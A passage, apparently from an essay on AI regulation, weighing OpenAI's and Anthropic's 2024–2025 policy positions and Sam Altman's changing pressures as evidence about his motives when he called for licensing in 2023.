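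The companies' conduct in 2024 and 2025 is more informative, because it came sooner after the Senate hearing and the models of those years had not yet given executives as strong a new reason for fear. This period includes OpenAI's letter on SB 1047, Altman's second Senate testimony and Anthropic's support for SB 53. These are still indirect evidence. Between his two Senate appearances, Altman survived an attempt by his board to remove him, lost many of the colleagues who worried most about safety, and came to need far more money from investors. He was under different pressures when he called for light rules in 2025 than when he asked for licences in 2023, so his later choice can't show which of those pressures, if any, already influenced him in 2023.
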